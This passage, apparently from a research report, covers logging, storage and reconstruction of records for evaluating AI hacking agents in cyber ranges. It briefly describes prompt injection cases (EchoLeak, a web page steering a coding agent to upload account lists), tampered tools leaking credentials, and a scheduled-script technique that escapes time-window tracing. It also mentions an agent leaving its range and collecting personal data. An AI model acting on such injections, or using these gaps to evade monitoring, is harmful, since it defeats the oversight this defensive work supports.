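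NodLink did best on both real attacks, scoring 0.92 and 0.94. It rates processes partly by their command lines, and the mining attack used encoded commands that were rare on that server. NodLink caught 86% of the malicious processes but also flagged 39,830 harmless ones. On the same data, Orthrus raised nine false alarms but found only nine of the 31,729 malicious nodes. On a machine whose normal activity changed daily, three of the detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless activity when no attack was under way.

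Repetition partly explains the large number of alerts. Each time a program runs, it becomes a new process with its own node, and in the mining case about 27,000 correct alerts from NodLink involved only 112 distinct entities. Grouping similar processes and treating any group of more than 20 as harmless lowered NodLink's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. With an AI agent that runs nearly the same command dozens of times, that rule might dismiss malicious activity as harmless.

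The study is limited by its data, which comes from one company that can't share it. The team found the real attacks by investigating alerts from a rule-based system, so any attack that triggered no rule was left out. The study also measured only detection. A low AUC means a detector would be a poor guide to where to start a trace, but it is little evidence of how well tracing works from a good starting point.

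### Events the logger loses

All of these methods assume that the log is complete. If the logger had dropped event 4 in the example, the backward trace from the archive would have stopped at the copier and never reached the login.

Sekar and colleagues measured how many events loggers lose by running programs that make a known number of system calls, such as a simulated mail server, and counting the calls that reached the log. On a small two-core machine, the research loggers CamFlow and PROVBPF lost about 66% and 98% of the mail server events the researchers checked. Sysdig, a widely used tool, captured everything only after the researchers slowed the programs to about a third of their normal speed. Auditd, the standard Linux audit program, lost nothing because it delayed the programs until it could keep up. As a result, the mail server took eight times as long, and a script that repeatedly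 starts a small program took five times as long.

Losses grew with the number of processor cores in use. On a 12-core machine, sysdig lost over 95% of events in the worst case, but almost none during software compilation, which involves heavy computation and few system calls. Two newer tools, Tracee and Tetragon, dropped about 90% of the mail server's events, though their developers may not have designed them for this kind of continuous logging.

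The team's own logger, eAudit, lost no events in any test, including one with 17 million system calls per second. It packs records tightly and passes them on in batches, which reduces the work per event. On the mail server and the script, it used 4% to 5% as much processor time as the programs themselves. Running time rose by 18% on average across all seven test programs, or by 5.8% without the three meant to push the machine to its limit. Sekar and colleagues designed both the tool and the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

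Loggers also hold records in memory before writing them out, and an attacker who gains administrator rights can kill the logger and destroy those records. At a random moment, CamFlow, sysdig and auditd had between about 52,000 and 435,000 records in memory. eAudit usually had a few hundred, or roughly a millisecond of activity, and it writes out the most revealing events, such as a change of privileges, immediately. Evaluators should copy logs to another machine, but this protects only the records that have already left memory.

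The tests used sustained heavy loads, whereas an AI agent's activity is probably more uneven. GPT-5.5's runs in AgentCyberRange took at least ten seconds per step on average, much of it presumably spent waiting for the model. But a single command can search a whole disk or try thousands of passwords, and the logger is most likely to drop events during such a burst. Before a run, an evaluator can repeat the measurement on each machine by running a program that makes a known number of calls and counting how many appear in the log.

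### What a test range makes easier

None of these studies involved an attack by an AI agent. King and Chen recorded attacks by strangers on the internet, DARPA employed human teams, and most other researchers staged attacks or ran ordinary programs. The tracing algorithm doesn't depend on who is attacking, because an agent's tools have to make system calls like any other program. But an agent that tries many things quickly and writes its own tools could change the size of the graph, the share of events lost and the detectors' scores.

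A range removes several problems that investigators face on a company network. Its machines start from a known state, so an earlier intruder can't have contaminated the records, as one did in the data theft that Xiao and colleagues studied. An analyst can also compare the disks before and after a run and use every changed file as a detection point. A run in AgentCyberRange lasts at most two hours, whereas advanced attackers stay hidden inside an organisation for an average of 188 days, according to a figure cited in Li and colleagues' survey. If a web server restarts with each run, the analyst doesn't have to sort through records of months of earlier visitors.

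The evaluator also knows that any connection from the agent's machine is part of the attack, so a forward trace can start there without a detector having to find anything. A backward trace can start at the agent's objective, such as a file it was supposed to reach. Nodes that appear in both traces are the best candidates for the intrusion path. Being able to trace without a detector matters because detectors performed poorly on Xiao and colleagues' Linux sandbox, averaging 0.51 even with harmless training data from the same machine.

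Dependency explosion can still occur in short runs. If the agent sends a web server 300 requests and one of them plants a webshell, the graph may link the webshell to every request the server process had read by then. Investigators would know that the agent planted it, since all 300 requests came from the agent, but not which exploit worked. The web server's log or a packet capture may show that. A Python session that the agent keeps open for an hour poses the same problem.

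Evaluators can prepare their machines in ways that companies rarely can, by choosing software with detailed logs or by splitting its processes into units. But some preparations change the target, and this can alter the run being recorded. An exploit that depends on the exact layout of a program in memory may fail once a tool like BEEP has added instructions to the program. Auditd's delays are tolerable when no customers are waiting, but they could make the agent's commands time out or use up its two hours.

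## What complete records cost to store, and what reduction discards

Adding storage doesn't change how an attack unfolds, whereas a slow logger or a modified program can. If storage is cheap enough, an evaluator can keep everything and doesn't have to guess which events will matter later. Large companies rarely have that option. *NodeMerge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate of 70 petabytes of host events a year for a bank with 200,000 computers. A range has a few dozen hosts that run for hours, so storing its records costs far less.

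### A budget for 120 runs

The following illustrative budget assumes ten-hour runs on a range of 25 hosts, with 20 megabits per second of traffic in total and 200 logged events per second on each host, at 300 bytes per event.

| | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Packets, one run | 20 million bits/s × 36,000 s ÷ 8 | 90 GB |
| Host events, one run | 25 hosts × 200 events/s × 36,000 s × 300 bytes | 54 GB |
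| Both, 120 runs | 144 GB × 120 | 17.3 TB |

The host figures work out to 5.2 GB per machine per day. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) gives published rates of about 1 GB a day for workstations and 3 to 33 GB for web servers. The 75 company machines that Tang and colleagues studied produced less, about 0.7 GB a day each.

The size of an event depends heavily on the file format. *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues) lists log sizes and event counts for five machines, which work out to 144 to 465 bytes per event. The seven datasets in *DEHYDRATOR* (Ying, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) are stored as JSON, a wordy text format, and average about 2,200 bytes per edge in the resulting graph. At that size, the 120 runs would need 58 TB.

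The traffic figure is the least certain. IARPA's recordings of 26 human attackers, including host logs, came to about 50 GB per attacker. A two-hour run like those in AgentCyberRange would need 29 GB at the rates assumed here.

Storage prices vary, but if we assume a round $20 per terabyte per month, 17.3 TB costs about $350 a month, or $700 with a second copy.

Keeping records searchable costs more than just storing them, because analysts want an indexed database on fast disks. By Tang and colleagues' figures, solid-state disks in 2018 cost five times as much as hard disks, which cost four times as much as tape. Indexes also take up space. Ying and colleagues loaded graphs averaging 1,599 MB into two common databases, PostgreSQL and Neo4j, where they grew to 1,818 MB and 1,770 MB respectively. Inam, Goyal and colleagues note in *FAuST* that commercial search products such as Splunk charge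 by the gigabyte.

An evaluator can avoid most of this expense by keeping compressed archives and loading a run into a database only when someone has a question about it. That means indexing 144 GB instead of 17 TB. But answering a question about all 120 runs, such as how often agents reused a stolen password, requires unpacking every archive.

### How transcripts grow

A language model doesn't remember earlier calls, so the harness usually sends it the whole conversation each time. If the harness also logs every call in full, the log will contain the first message once for each call. Suppose there are n calls and each adds k tokens (a token is a short piece of text, about four characters in English). The log then contains

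k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens.

If the harness logs the full conversation with every call, a run of 1,000 calls that each add 2,000 tokens produces about a billion tokens, or 4 GB of text. Storing each message once would reduce this to two million tokens, or 8 MB. Even 4 GB is small beside 144 GB of packets and host events. But with the repeated text, a search for a phrase could return the same passage hundreds of times, and an AI model reading the log would have to process 500 times as much text.

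Models accept only a limited amount of input, which slows the log's growth. If the harness sends at most the latest 200,000 tokens, each call after the hundredth adds the same amount to the log, and the total is about 190 million tokens. But with this limit, a simple list of messages no longer shows which ones the model received at step 700. The harness can preserve this information by numbering the messages, storing each one once, and recording the numbers of the messages it sent with each call. If it also stores and numbers any summary that replaces old messages, a reader of the log can rebuild every call exactly.

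### Deleting events from host logs

Transcripts compress without loss because their repeated parts are identical. Host events are rarely identical, since each has its own timestamp, so many researchers have tried to identify events that an investigation doesn't need.

*LogGC* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) adapts the idea of garbage collection, in which a program frees memory it no longer uses. When a process writes and then deletes a temporary file that no other process has touched, LogGC removes the events about that file. Hossain and colleagues point out that LogGC saves much space only on machines where programs are split into units, as they are with BEEP.

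Causality-preserving reduction removes repeated events. If a program writes to a file twice and reads nothing in between, the method drops the second write because it can't pass on any new information from elsewhere.

Hossain and colleagues' dependence-preserving reduction goes further than causality-preserving reduction by considering the whole graph. Suppose a program reads file A, writes file B, and does this a thousand times while A stays the same. Causality-preserving reduction keeps all 2,000 events because the reads and writes alternate. Dependence-preserving reduction keeps one read and one write, which are enough to show that B depends on A. It deletes only reads, writes and loads, which typically make up over 95% of events, and keeps every process start, deletion and change of permissions.

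Their method has two versions. Full reduction preserves the results of every backward and forward trace. Source reduction preserves only what an analyst needs to trace back to an entry point and then forward from it. On logs from five machines, full reduction left a seventh of the events and source reduction about a ninth. A laptop could process nearly a million events per second, and the reduced graph of 72.6 million events took up 111 MB of memory, small enough to search without a database. The logs on disk became 35 times smaller with full reduction and 41 times smaller with source reduction, but a factor of eight came from a more compact file format, which an evaluator could adopt without deleting anything.

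Tang and colleagues' NodeMerge reduces the events logged when programs start. A program that reads the same 100 libraries and settings files at each launch produces 100,000 events in 1,000 launches. NodeMerge learns these sets of files from past logs and replaces the reads of each set with a single event. It shrank the logs of some workloads by a factor of 75.7, but in one of Inam and colleagues' tests, on DARPA data, it removed only 10%.

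Combining reduction methods adds little. Inam and colleagues rebuilt eight methods and ran them on DARPA's recordings. Source reduction alone removed 87.3% of the data, and all eight together removed 90.7%. With all eight on, their program handled about 790 events per second. That was enough for DARPA's machines, which produced fewer than 500 per second, but only slightly more than the 2.5 million an hour (about 694 per second) that GrAALF's developers reported for a single computer.

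### Encoding without deletion

A general compression program such as gzip loses no data and suits an archive, but an analyst has to unpack the file before searching it. Two recent systems are designed to keep the graph both small and searchable.

DEHYDRATOR replaces long names with short numbers and full timestamps with offsets from the earliest one. It then groups all the edges that lead into a node, because backward tracing retrieves those edges together. It trains a small neural network to reproduce the grouped records and saves a table of corrections for the characters the network gets wrong. The average graph shrank by about 85%, to 247 MB.

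The grouped records took up 76 MB before training, and adding the network and its corrections raised the total to 192 MB. Ying and colleagues kept the network because it can answer many queries in one batch. Storing a graph with it took 53 minutes on average, compared with 45 seconds in PostgreSQL and 21 seconds in Neo4j. For the most connected quarter of starting points, a four-step trace took 395 seconds, which was slower than Neo4j (67 seconds) but faster than PostgreSQL (487 seconds).

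*LESS* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates the connections in a graph from the descriptions attached to them. It stores the connections in a small machine-learning model, again with a correction table, and stores each description as a list of edits to a similar one nearby. On five DARPA datasets, the compressed graph was about 2.5% of its original size. SEAL, an older encoding, needed 98 MB where LESS needed 36 MB, but SEAL stored the data almost six times as fast and returned about ten times as many events per second.

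LESS also has to rebuild the connections before the first search. This took 68 to 96 seconds on the DARPA data, but 83 minutes on a graph from a 208 GB log. Cheng and colleagues found that smaller slices worked better, which suits an evaluator who stores each run separately.

In these papers, "lossless" means that nothing in the graph is lost, but the graph may already omit most of the log. Ying and colleagues' raw logs average 39 GB and their graphs 1.6 GB. DEHYDRATOR keeps a name and a type for each node, and a source, destination, time and operation for each edge. It can accept more fields. With only the published ones, an analyst could see that the agent ran a copying program but not which options it typed. An evaluator who uses such a system for searching should also keep the raw log.

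### Keeping the start of each connection

Packet recorders usually save space by storing only the start of long connections. The Time Machine, a network recorder from the 2000s, kept each connection only up to a set size. This works because a few large transfers often account for most of the traffic, while logins, requests and error messages tend to come early in a connection. With a limit of 20 kilobytes, a 2 GB download takes up 20 kilobytes, and a flow record still shows the download's full length.

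The method loses little useful data from SSH sessions, because the analyst can't read their contents anyway. It is riskier for web attacks. If an agent sends forty exploit attempts over one connection, each taking a kilobyte with its reply, the recorder would keep the first twenty and discard the rest, including any that worked. It would also keep only the beginning of a file that the agent steals. In a range, an evaluator could apply the limit only to background traffic and keep every packet to or from a machine the agent has reached.

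### What the deleted events would have shown

Michael and colleagues measured how many relevant events survive log reduction, whereas researchers had usually defended reduction by showing that an analyst could still solve a chosen case. The team ran six known exploits on virtual machines, and two team members marked every log event on a forward trace from the point of entry. The team then applied its own versions of the reduction methods.

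Three measures score how much of a log survives reduction, each for a different kind of attacker. The strictest counts every event, because an attacker could pass information through the timing of events alone. Its score is the share of events kept, 1 − |E \ E′| / |E|, where E is the set of original events and E′ is the set that survives. The second measure counts only events that represent a new flow of information. The third also excludes flows that occur in normal activity, leaving only those specific to the attack.

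Michael and colleagues also built LogApprox, a method designed to do well on the third measure. It learns patterns in the names of files a program uses, such as a series of numbered temporary files, and treats all files that match a pattern as one. It does not change process or network events.

| Method | Reduction first reported | Reduction in the re-test | Attack-specific events kept, six exploits |
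|---|---|---|---|
| Causality-preserving | 1.3–3.4× | 1.3× | 100% |
| LogGC (basic version) | up to 77× | 1.6× | 96–99% |
| LogApprox | – | 2.9× | 100% |
| Full dependence-preserving | 4.5–91.5× | 6.6× | 7–94% (both versions) |
| Source dependence-preserving | 4.5–122.5× | 11.2× | |

The first and second columns aren't quite comparable. The 91.5× and 122.5× figures come from a server where Hossain and colleagues' file format alone saved a factor of 15. The re-test used one DARPA dataset and didn't count any saving from file format.

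Hossain and colleagues proved that a trace through logs shrunk by dependence-preserving reduction reaches the same files, processes and connections as a trace through the full logs, and it can do so with 7% of the events. The method merges repeated events into one with a start and an end time, so it loses how often something happened and exactly when. The reduced logs may be enough to show which path an intruder took, but they aren't enough to judge noisiness, which depends largely on how often and how fast things happened. Low scores for the method therefore don't refute the proof.

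Inam and colleagues also found that reducing a log can weaken attack detection. They trained DeepLog, a detector that learns normal sequences of log events, on full and reduced versions of a DARPA recording. On the full log, it caught 27 of the 31 one-second windows that contained attack activity. After causality-preserving reduction, it caught 25 of 31. After source reduction, it caught 4 of 28, and false alarms rose from 24 to 78. These are small numbers from one case and one detector, but an evaluator can't use a heavily reduced log to test whether a defender's software would have detected an agent.

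### Would the failed attempts survive?

None of these papers tested whether reduction preserves the failed attempts that a study of AI agents needs, and all six of Michael and colleagues' exploits worked. What follows is inferred from how the methods work.

LogGC seems likely to delete the records of many failed attempts. An agent that writes an exploit script, runs it without success and deletes it leaves behind a terminated process and a deleted file, whose records LogGC is designed to remove. Michael and colleagues raise a similar worry that LogGC may remove evidence of an intruder sending data out, because network connections also disappear when they close.

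Dependence-preserving reduction would probably merge failed attempts. Hossain and colleagues treat everything a program reads from one remote address and port within about ten minutes as coming from a single source, so three hundred exploit attempts over one connection could become one edge. Attempts over separate connections would be more likely to stay separate, because each connection normally uses a new port on the agent's side. Hossain and colleagues also left file openings out of their analysis because they considered reads and writes more informative. So if the agent tries to open the payroll file and the system refuses, no read follows, and the attempt doesn't appear in the reduced log.

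LogApprox could hide guesses at file names. Michael and colleagues considered an attacker who tries variations on a name until the software learns a pattern, but dismissed this as too conspicuous to be useful. An agent might do the same without meaning to hide anything, by trying likely names for backup files. Causality-preserving reduction looks safest here because an exchange of attempts and replies alternates between reads and writes, which the method keeps.

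The packet capture and the transcript would still show many of these failures. They would help less with a program the agent left running on the file server, because the program's failed attempts never crossed the network.

With the budget above, an evaluator has little reason to take the risk. Cutting host events by a factor of seven would save 5.6 TB over 120 runs, or about $110 a month at the assumed price, and the packets would still fill 10.8 TB. The tradeoff is different for a bank with petabytes of logs, which would save much more. An evaluator can store the full log and use a reduced copy to make tracing faster.

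### How long to keep the records

Companies often delete detailed logs within days, according to Michael and colleagues. Inam and colleagues write that security products tend to overwrite their oldest records after a few days or months, and that some store recent logs only if an analyst asks. Intruders on company networks often stay hidden for longer than these records are kept.

In August 2021, the White House budget office's memorandum M-21-31 required US federal agencies to keep most logs in active storage for at least 12 months and in an archive for another 18, but full packet captures for only 72 hours. Those requirements may have changed since. For a cyber range, 72 hours would be too short, because an experiment may still be running after three days.

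New questions about a range run can come up long after it ends, as when CAISI returned to its old transcripts. Transcripts, alerts, the detection rules in force, and flow records are small enough to keep indefinitely. At 1–5% of traffic, flow records for all 120 runs would take 0.1–0.5 TB. The range could delete packets and host logs after a fixed term, except for runs that nobody has fully explained. If space runs out, Michael and colleagues suggest that a heavily reduced log covering a long period can be more useful than a detailed log covering a short one, since it preserves basic facts such as how the intruder got in.

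### Showing that nobody altered the records

Old records are useful only if people can trust them. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) reports that intruders regularly tamper with system logs to hide their activity. Two kinds of storage defend against this. Tamper-resistant storage, such as a remote server or a drive that can't overwrite data, makes logs hard to change, while tamper-evident storage reveals changes afterwards.

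Tamper evidence relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. A logger can chain its records by calculating

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is the new record, H the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ the fingerprint of everything before it. If someone later changes record 50, fingerprint 50 no longer matches, and neither does any that follows. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) proves a similar result for hardware benchmarks linked in a graph: an audit detects any altered byte unless someone has found two inputs with the same hash. The audit time grows only in proportion to the size of the archive.

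An intruder who controls the whole archive could change a record and recalculate every later fingerprint, so the evaluator has to keep the last fingerprint outside the archive. For example, a laboratory could send it to an outside auditor on the day of the run and hand over the records months later.

To check one record in a chain, the auditor needs all the later ones. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and so on until one is left at the top. One run in the budget has 180 million host events, and checking any one of them would take 28 fingerprints, less than a kilobyte. *vCause* (2026) arranges such trees by process or file and by time, so an analyst can verify the results of a provenance search against a single top fingerprint.

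Matching fingerprints don't show that a record was accurate in the first place. If an agent kills the logger while records are still in memory, or feeds it false events, the fingerprints will still match. A fingerprint of the full log also can't verify a reduced copy, so the evaluator has to keep the full log or fingerprint both.

### Secrets in the records

A complete record of an attack contains whatever the attacker saw. The transcript includes the "backup" password and any file the agent printed, and may include working exploit code. If the evaluator has saved session keys, anyone who obtains both the keys and the packet capture can also read the encrypted web traffic. Inam and colleagues had to use DARPA's staged recordings because companies consider their own logs too sensitive to publish.

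Most secrets in a range are invented, so they are easier to manage than those on a company network. The evaluator can issue passwords that stop working when the range resets. Other secrets are real, such as the key the harness uses to pay for model calls, or personal data that an agent collects if it gets out of the range, as in AISI's July 2026 exercise. Publishing a transcript can also spoil the test, since a later agent might find the solution online, as GPT-5 did on Cybench.

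Blacking out passwords would damage the reconstruction, because analysts link the script on the web server to the 14:02 login by the password that appears in both. An evaluator can preserve the link by replacing each secret with its own label wherever it appears, so that an analyst sees "password 7" in both the script and the login command. But the replacement program has to recognise the secret in every form, and agents often encode text before sending it. It is therefore safer to keep the original under encryption, store the session keys separately from the packets, and give most analysts the labelled copy.

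## Matching agent transcripts to network and host records

An analyst who finds "password 7" in both a script and a login command still has to show that this command caused the 14:02 login. The command is in the transcript, the login is in the file server's log, and neither entry refers to the other. If the agent made several attempts in the same minute, the analyst can't tell which one succeeded by matching times.

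### What each record leaves out

The transcript is usually the only record of options that the agent considered and dropped. Suppose the agent had also found an SSH key on the web server, written that the key needed a passphrase, and tried the password instead. The host logs might show that a program read the key file, but not why the agent never used the key. The transcript also contains the agent's stated aim. Zheng, Yu and colleagues point out in *AgentSight* (2025) that an agent writing a data analysis script and an agent writing malware look the same in a system call log. The agent's statements are useful evidence of its plan, though models don't always write down the reasoning behind an action.

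Host logs and network traffic show the effects of an agent's actions. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that an application's own trace may omit what generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes do. A script left running in the background could copy files for ten minutes, fail on its first line, or schedule a job to start after the run, and the transcript might be the same in all three cases.

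King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measured how useful each record is for detecting malicious sessions. They collected 4,047 sessions, some with tampered tools or planted instructions, and recorded both the transcript and the system calls, with about 3,500 logged events per session. They then tested how well ten detectors separated malicious sessions from harmless ones. The table shows the detectors' average AUC for three of the twelve attack types, where guessing scores 0.5.

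| Attack | Transcript and tool descriptions | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Planted text in material the agent retrieves | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In the first attack, the tool read and wrote the credentials without mentioning either step in its output, so the transcript omitted both. The second attack changed only text and left no distinctive system calls. Using the transcript and system calls together gave the best score for 11 of the 12 attack types, though sometimes by a tiny margin. Most of these were attacks on an agent rather than by one, and telling good sessions from bad is easier than reconstructing them. But a script launched by an attacking agent would leave the same gap in the transcript as the tampered tool did.

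### Capturing the transcript

The simplest method is for the agent's own software to write the log. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) describes an attack agent, Cochise, that saves all its exchanges with the model and the test network in a time-stamped file. This suits evaluators who wrote the agent themselves. Commercial coding agents each have their own log format, so an evaluator comparing several would have to convert their logs to a common one.

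In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues avoid this with a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and the model service. An adapter for each agent changes the address for model requests to that of the proxy, which runs in the same container. For each exchange, the proxy records the time, the model's input and response, any tool calls, the number of tokens, any errors, and any changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input). The evaluation software stores these records with the task settings, the grader's output, the agent's final report and the reason the run ended, so researchers can tell whether an agent gave up or lost its connection to the model. They can read each run step by step in a web viewer, beside the grader's evidence.

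A proxy records when the model issued a command, but not when the command ran. If the response arrived at 14:02:03 and the next request left at 14:02:40, the command presumably ran sometime in those 37 seconds. If one response contains three commands, all three get the same interval. The proxy also records only the output that the harness sent to the model, which may be shorter than the command's original output.

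Recording at the point where tools run gives better timestamps. *Cyber-Agent-Flow* (Acosta, Nazim and colleagues) describes a system in which the agent reaches its hacking tools through a broker, a server that starts each tool and returns its output. The system logs prompts, responses, tool calls, outputs and timing, and a human analyst can add notes during the run. The team tested it on one run in which the agent had to break into a web server and use it to reach an internal server. The agent repeated identical scans and confused the ordinary command line with the consoles of its attack tools. A command typed into the wrong console may never start a program, so the mistake might not appear in host logs.

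The timing results from that run are weak evidence. A language model read the logs and estimated that the agent took about 50 minutes to reach the internal network, and that an efficient agent would have needed 11. With start and end times for every tool call, a short script could have calculated exactly how long the agent took.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what developers should keep so that investigators can explain harm caused by an agent. Their list has three parts:

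- Activity logs contain the system and user prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning and actions, and the inputs and outputs of other components. Each entry needs a time and identifiers for the session and the model or component.
- System records contain the exact model version, settings such as random seeds, and a log of changes to the model and its surrounding software.
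- Tool records contain each tool's version, the actions the agent attempted with it, any errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or the agent works in a riskier setting. One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. Public information doesn't show whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. The researchers argue that investigators would need the logs and the model's reasoning to find out.

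The framework covers agents in ordinary use, but most of it applies to attack runs. Tool state is probably the easiest item to overlook. In a range, it includes open shells, tunnels between machines and the passwords loaded into an attack tool. Without a record of it, a reader may not be able to tell which machine a one-word command such as "run" targeted.

### Joining the records

Times from different machines are comparable only if the clocks agree. Machines usually get the time from a common server and stay within milliseconds of each other on a local network, but a virtual machine restored from a snapshot may briefly show an old time. At the start and end of each run, an evaluator can send every host a request containing a unique string and compare the string's timestamps in the logs. If the file server's clock is three seconds slow, the analyst adds three seconds to its entries. Otherwise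 the server may seem to run commands before the agent sends them.

Every record also needs a run identifier, and every tool call needs its own number. King, Zhang and colleagues gave each session its own container and its own system call tracer, which followed only that session's processes. They checked this with 30 sessions, run three at a time, and found none of the 8,240 logged events in the wrong session's log. This method ties an event to a run but not to a tool call. To identify the call, the harness can start each command through a small wrapper program with the call number in its command line. The number then appears in the log of process starts, and every process descended from the wrapper belongs to that call.

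The number doesn't follow the agent to other machines. When the agent opens an SSH session on the file server, the new processes there descend from the server's SSH service, not the wrapper. The analyst can link those processes to the agent through the network connection, which both machines can log with its addresses, ports and time. The analyst should also identify each process by its host, process number and start time, because operating systems reuse process numbers.

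Where these keys are missing, the analyst has to rely on time. If call i ran from sᵢ to eᵢ, an event from source r is a candidate when its corrected time t satisfies

sᵢ − c ≤ t ≤ eᵢ + c + dᵣ,

where c is the largest remaining clock error and dᵣ is the longest delay expected from that source. A packet capture needs almost no allowance for delay, while a security product may need minutes. A file name, address or command that appears in both the call and the event can narrow the candidates further.

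Someone then has to review the events that match several calls, the events that match none, and the calls with no matching event. A call may have no matching event because the command never ran, the logger lost the event, or the window was too short.

AgentSight automates much of this matching on the agent's own machine. It reads the model traffic before encryption and after decryption while recording system calls. It links the two by process ancestry, matching text, and timing, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after each model response. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 and preserved the chain from the web page to the upload. It slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. Zheng and colleagues describe the links as definitive, but they don't report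 how often the links are wrong.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that such a method would miss. An agent writes a script, schedules it to run every hour, and exits. An hour later the system's scheduler starts the script, which connects to the attacker. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, and the connection falls far outside the time window. AgentSight also discards events from unrelated processes as it records, so an analyst couldn't search for the connection later.

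AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and passes the label along as processes start other processes and write files. The scheduler takes on the label when it opens the labelled script, and so does the connection that follows. AgentLoupe traced this staged attack and one other back to the original exchange. It slowed three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. The labels exist only in the memory of the machine running AgentLoupe, so they wouldn't follow an agent to other machines in a range. An analyst with a full host log can recover the same kind of link afterwards from a provenance graph.

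### One tool call, several events

Suppose that at 14:05 the agent makes two overlapping calls, each over its own SSH connection to the file server. Call 51 lasts from 14:05:00 to 14:05:12 and runs collect.sh, a script the agent downloaded earlier without reading. Call 52 lasts from 14:05:03 to 14:05:07 and prints the payroll file. The analyst allows one second for clock error and two for delay, so the windows are 14:04:59 to 14:05:15 for call 51 and 14:05:02 to 14:05:10 for call 52.

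| Time | Event on the file server | Calls that fit by time | Calls that fit by process and connection too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05:01 | A shell starts collect.sh | 51 | 51 |
| 14:05:03 | collect.sh starts a file search | 51, 52 | 51 |
| 14:05:04 | A shell starts a program to print the payroll file | 51, 52 | 52 |
| 14:05:05 | The EDR product reports that "backup" read the payroll file, but not which process did so | 51, 52 | 51, 52 |
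| 14:05:06 | collect.sh starts an archiver | 51, 52 | 51 |
| 14:05:08 | collect.sh starts an upload program, which opens two connections to the web server | 51, 52 | 51 |
| 14:20:00 | The task scheduler starts a program that connects to the web server | None | None |

Call 51 produced four processes and two connections. Five of the seven events could belong to either call if matched by time alone. The parent process shows which call produced four of those five, because each call had its own shell.

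The EDR report at 14:05:05 fits both calls even after this check, since the file search may also have opened the payroll file. This doesn't matter if the analyst only needs to know whether the agent's activity reached the file. To determine which call opened it, the analyst needs an audit log with the process number. Without one, the analyst should list both calls as possible.

The event at 14:20 doesn't match any call. A backward trace might show that the scheduler read a job file that collect.sh wrote at 14:05:09. In that case, call 51 caused the connection, although the transcript doesn't mention a scheduled job. If the job file had been on the server before the run, the event would be ordinary background activity. Extending the window to 15 minutes would have matched the event to call 51, but also to every other call the agent made in that time.

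### Keystrokes without times

The keylogs in IARPA's recordings of human attackers illustrate the problem of a record without timestamps. They list every key participants pressed, in order, with one file per session, but not when each key was pressed. A separate history of terminal commands gives times to the second.

An analyst can match commands that appear in both the keystroke record and the terminal history, then place the other keystrokes between them. This works poorly for text typed into a web browser, a password prompt or an attack tool's console, because none of it enters the terminal history. The keystrokes also won't match the command in the history if a participant completed a file name with the Tab key or recalled an old command with an arrow key.

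Suppose a participant opened an attack tool at 10:00, returned to the terminal at 10:25, and typed three passwords in between, with no timestamps on the keystrokes. If the target logged three failed logins, the analyst can pair them with the passwords in order. If it logged only two, or a scanning program also caused failures, the analyst can't tell which password went with which failure. The dataset includes video of each participant's screen, which might resolve the question, but someone would have to find and watch the right 25 minutes. Timestamps would have helped match the passwords to the failures, and would have added only a few bytes per keystroke.

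*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) presents another set of human attack recordings and describes its keystroke logs, shell histories, system events and packet captures as synchronised. Someone evaluating AI agents would repeat IARPA's problem by saving a transcript as a plain list of messages with one date for the whole run.

AI transcripts record intentions better than either dataset does. IARPA asked participants about their preferred attack paths in questionnaires before and after the challenges. An agent often states its plan right before it acts, so the analyst can compare the plan with what followed.

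### A commercial attacker against a commercial defender

Even with accurate clocks, the defender's software can make records hard to match. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) reports 20 automated penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) against Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used commercial EDR product. The attacker was NodeZero, a commercial tool that chains attack steps without human direction. NodeZero logs its actions and whether they succeeded, but the study doesn't present it as a language model agent, and its records contain no stated reasoning.

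The lab was an enlarged version of GOAD, a public design for a vulnerable company network that Cochise also used. It had seven Windows machines, one Linux machine and three separately administered groups of accounts. The study mainly aimed to develop a way of evaluating AI models that configure commercial EDR products. To test the method, two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, chose which Defender rules to switch on between attacks. Over nine days, the team collected about 2,388 attacker events and 207,000 Defender records. The paper calls the Defender records alerts, but there were more than 10,000 per test, so many were probably ordinary event records.

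After each test, the experiment software fetched NodeZero's log, Defender's records and the Windows event logs on each machine, since Defender doesn't reliably forward all of those. It then processed each attacker event in seven steps:

1. Label the event with its ATT&CK technique.
2. Flag it if it succeeded although an active rule should have stopped it.
3. Add the machines and passwords the attacker later gained because of it.
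4. List the Defender rules meant for that technique.
5. Attach the stolen credentials and remote sessions in use at the time.
6. Classify it as reconnaissance, credential theft, lateral movement, privilege escalation or reaching the objective.
7. Match it with Defender's records for the same machine, within a time window that allows for delays and clock drift.

Only the last step joins the two sides' records. For one test, the paper gives a total of 3,479 joined events, more than all the attacker events in the study. The reported detection rates of 86% to 100% therefore can't be the share of attacker actions that Defender noticed.

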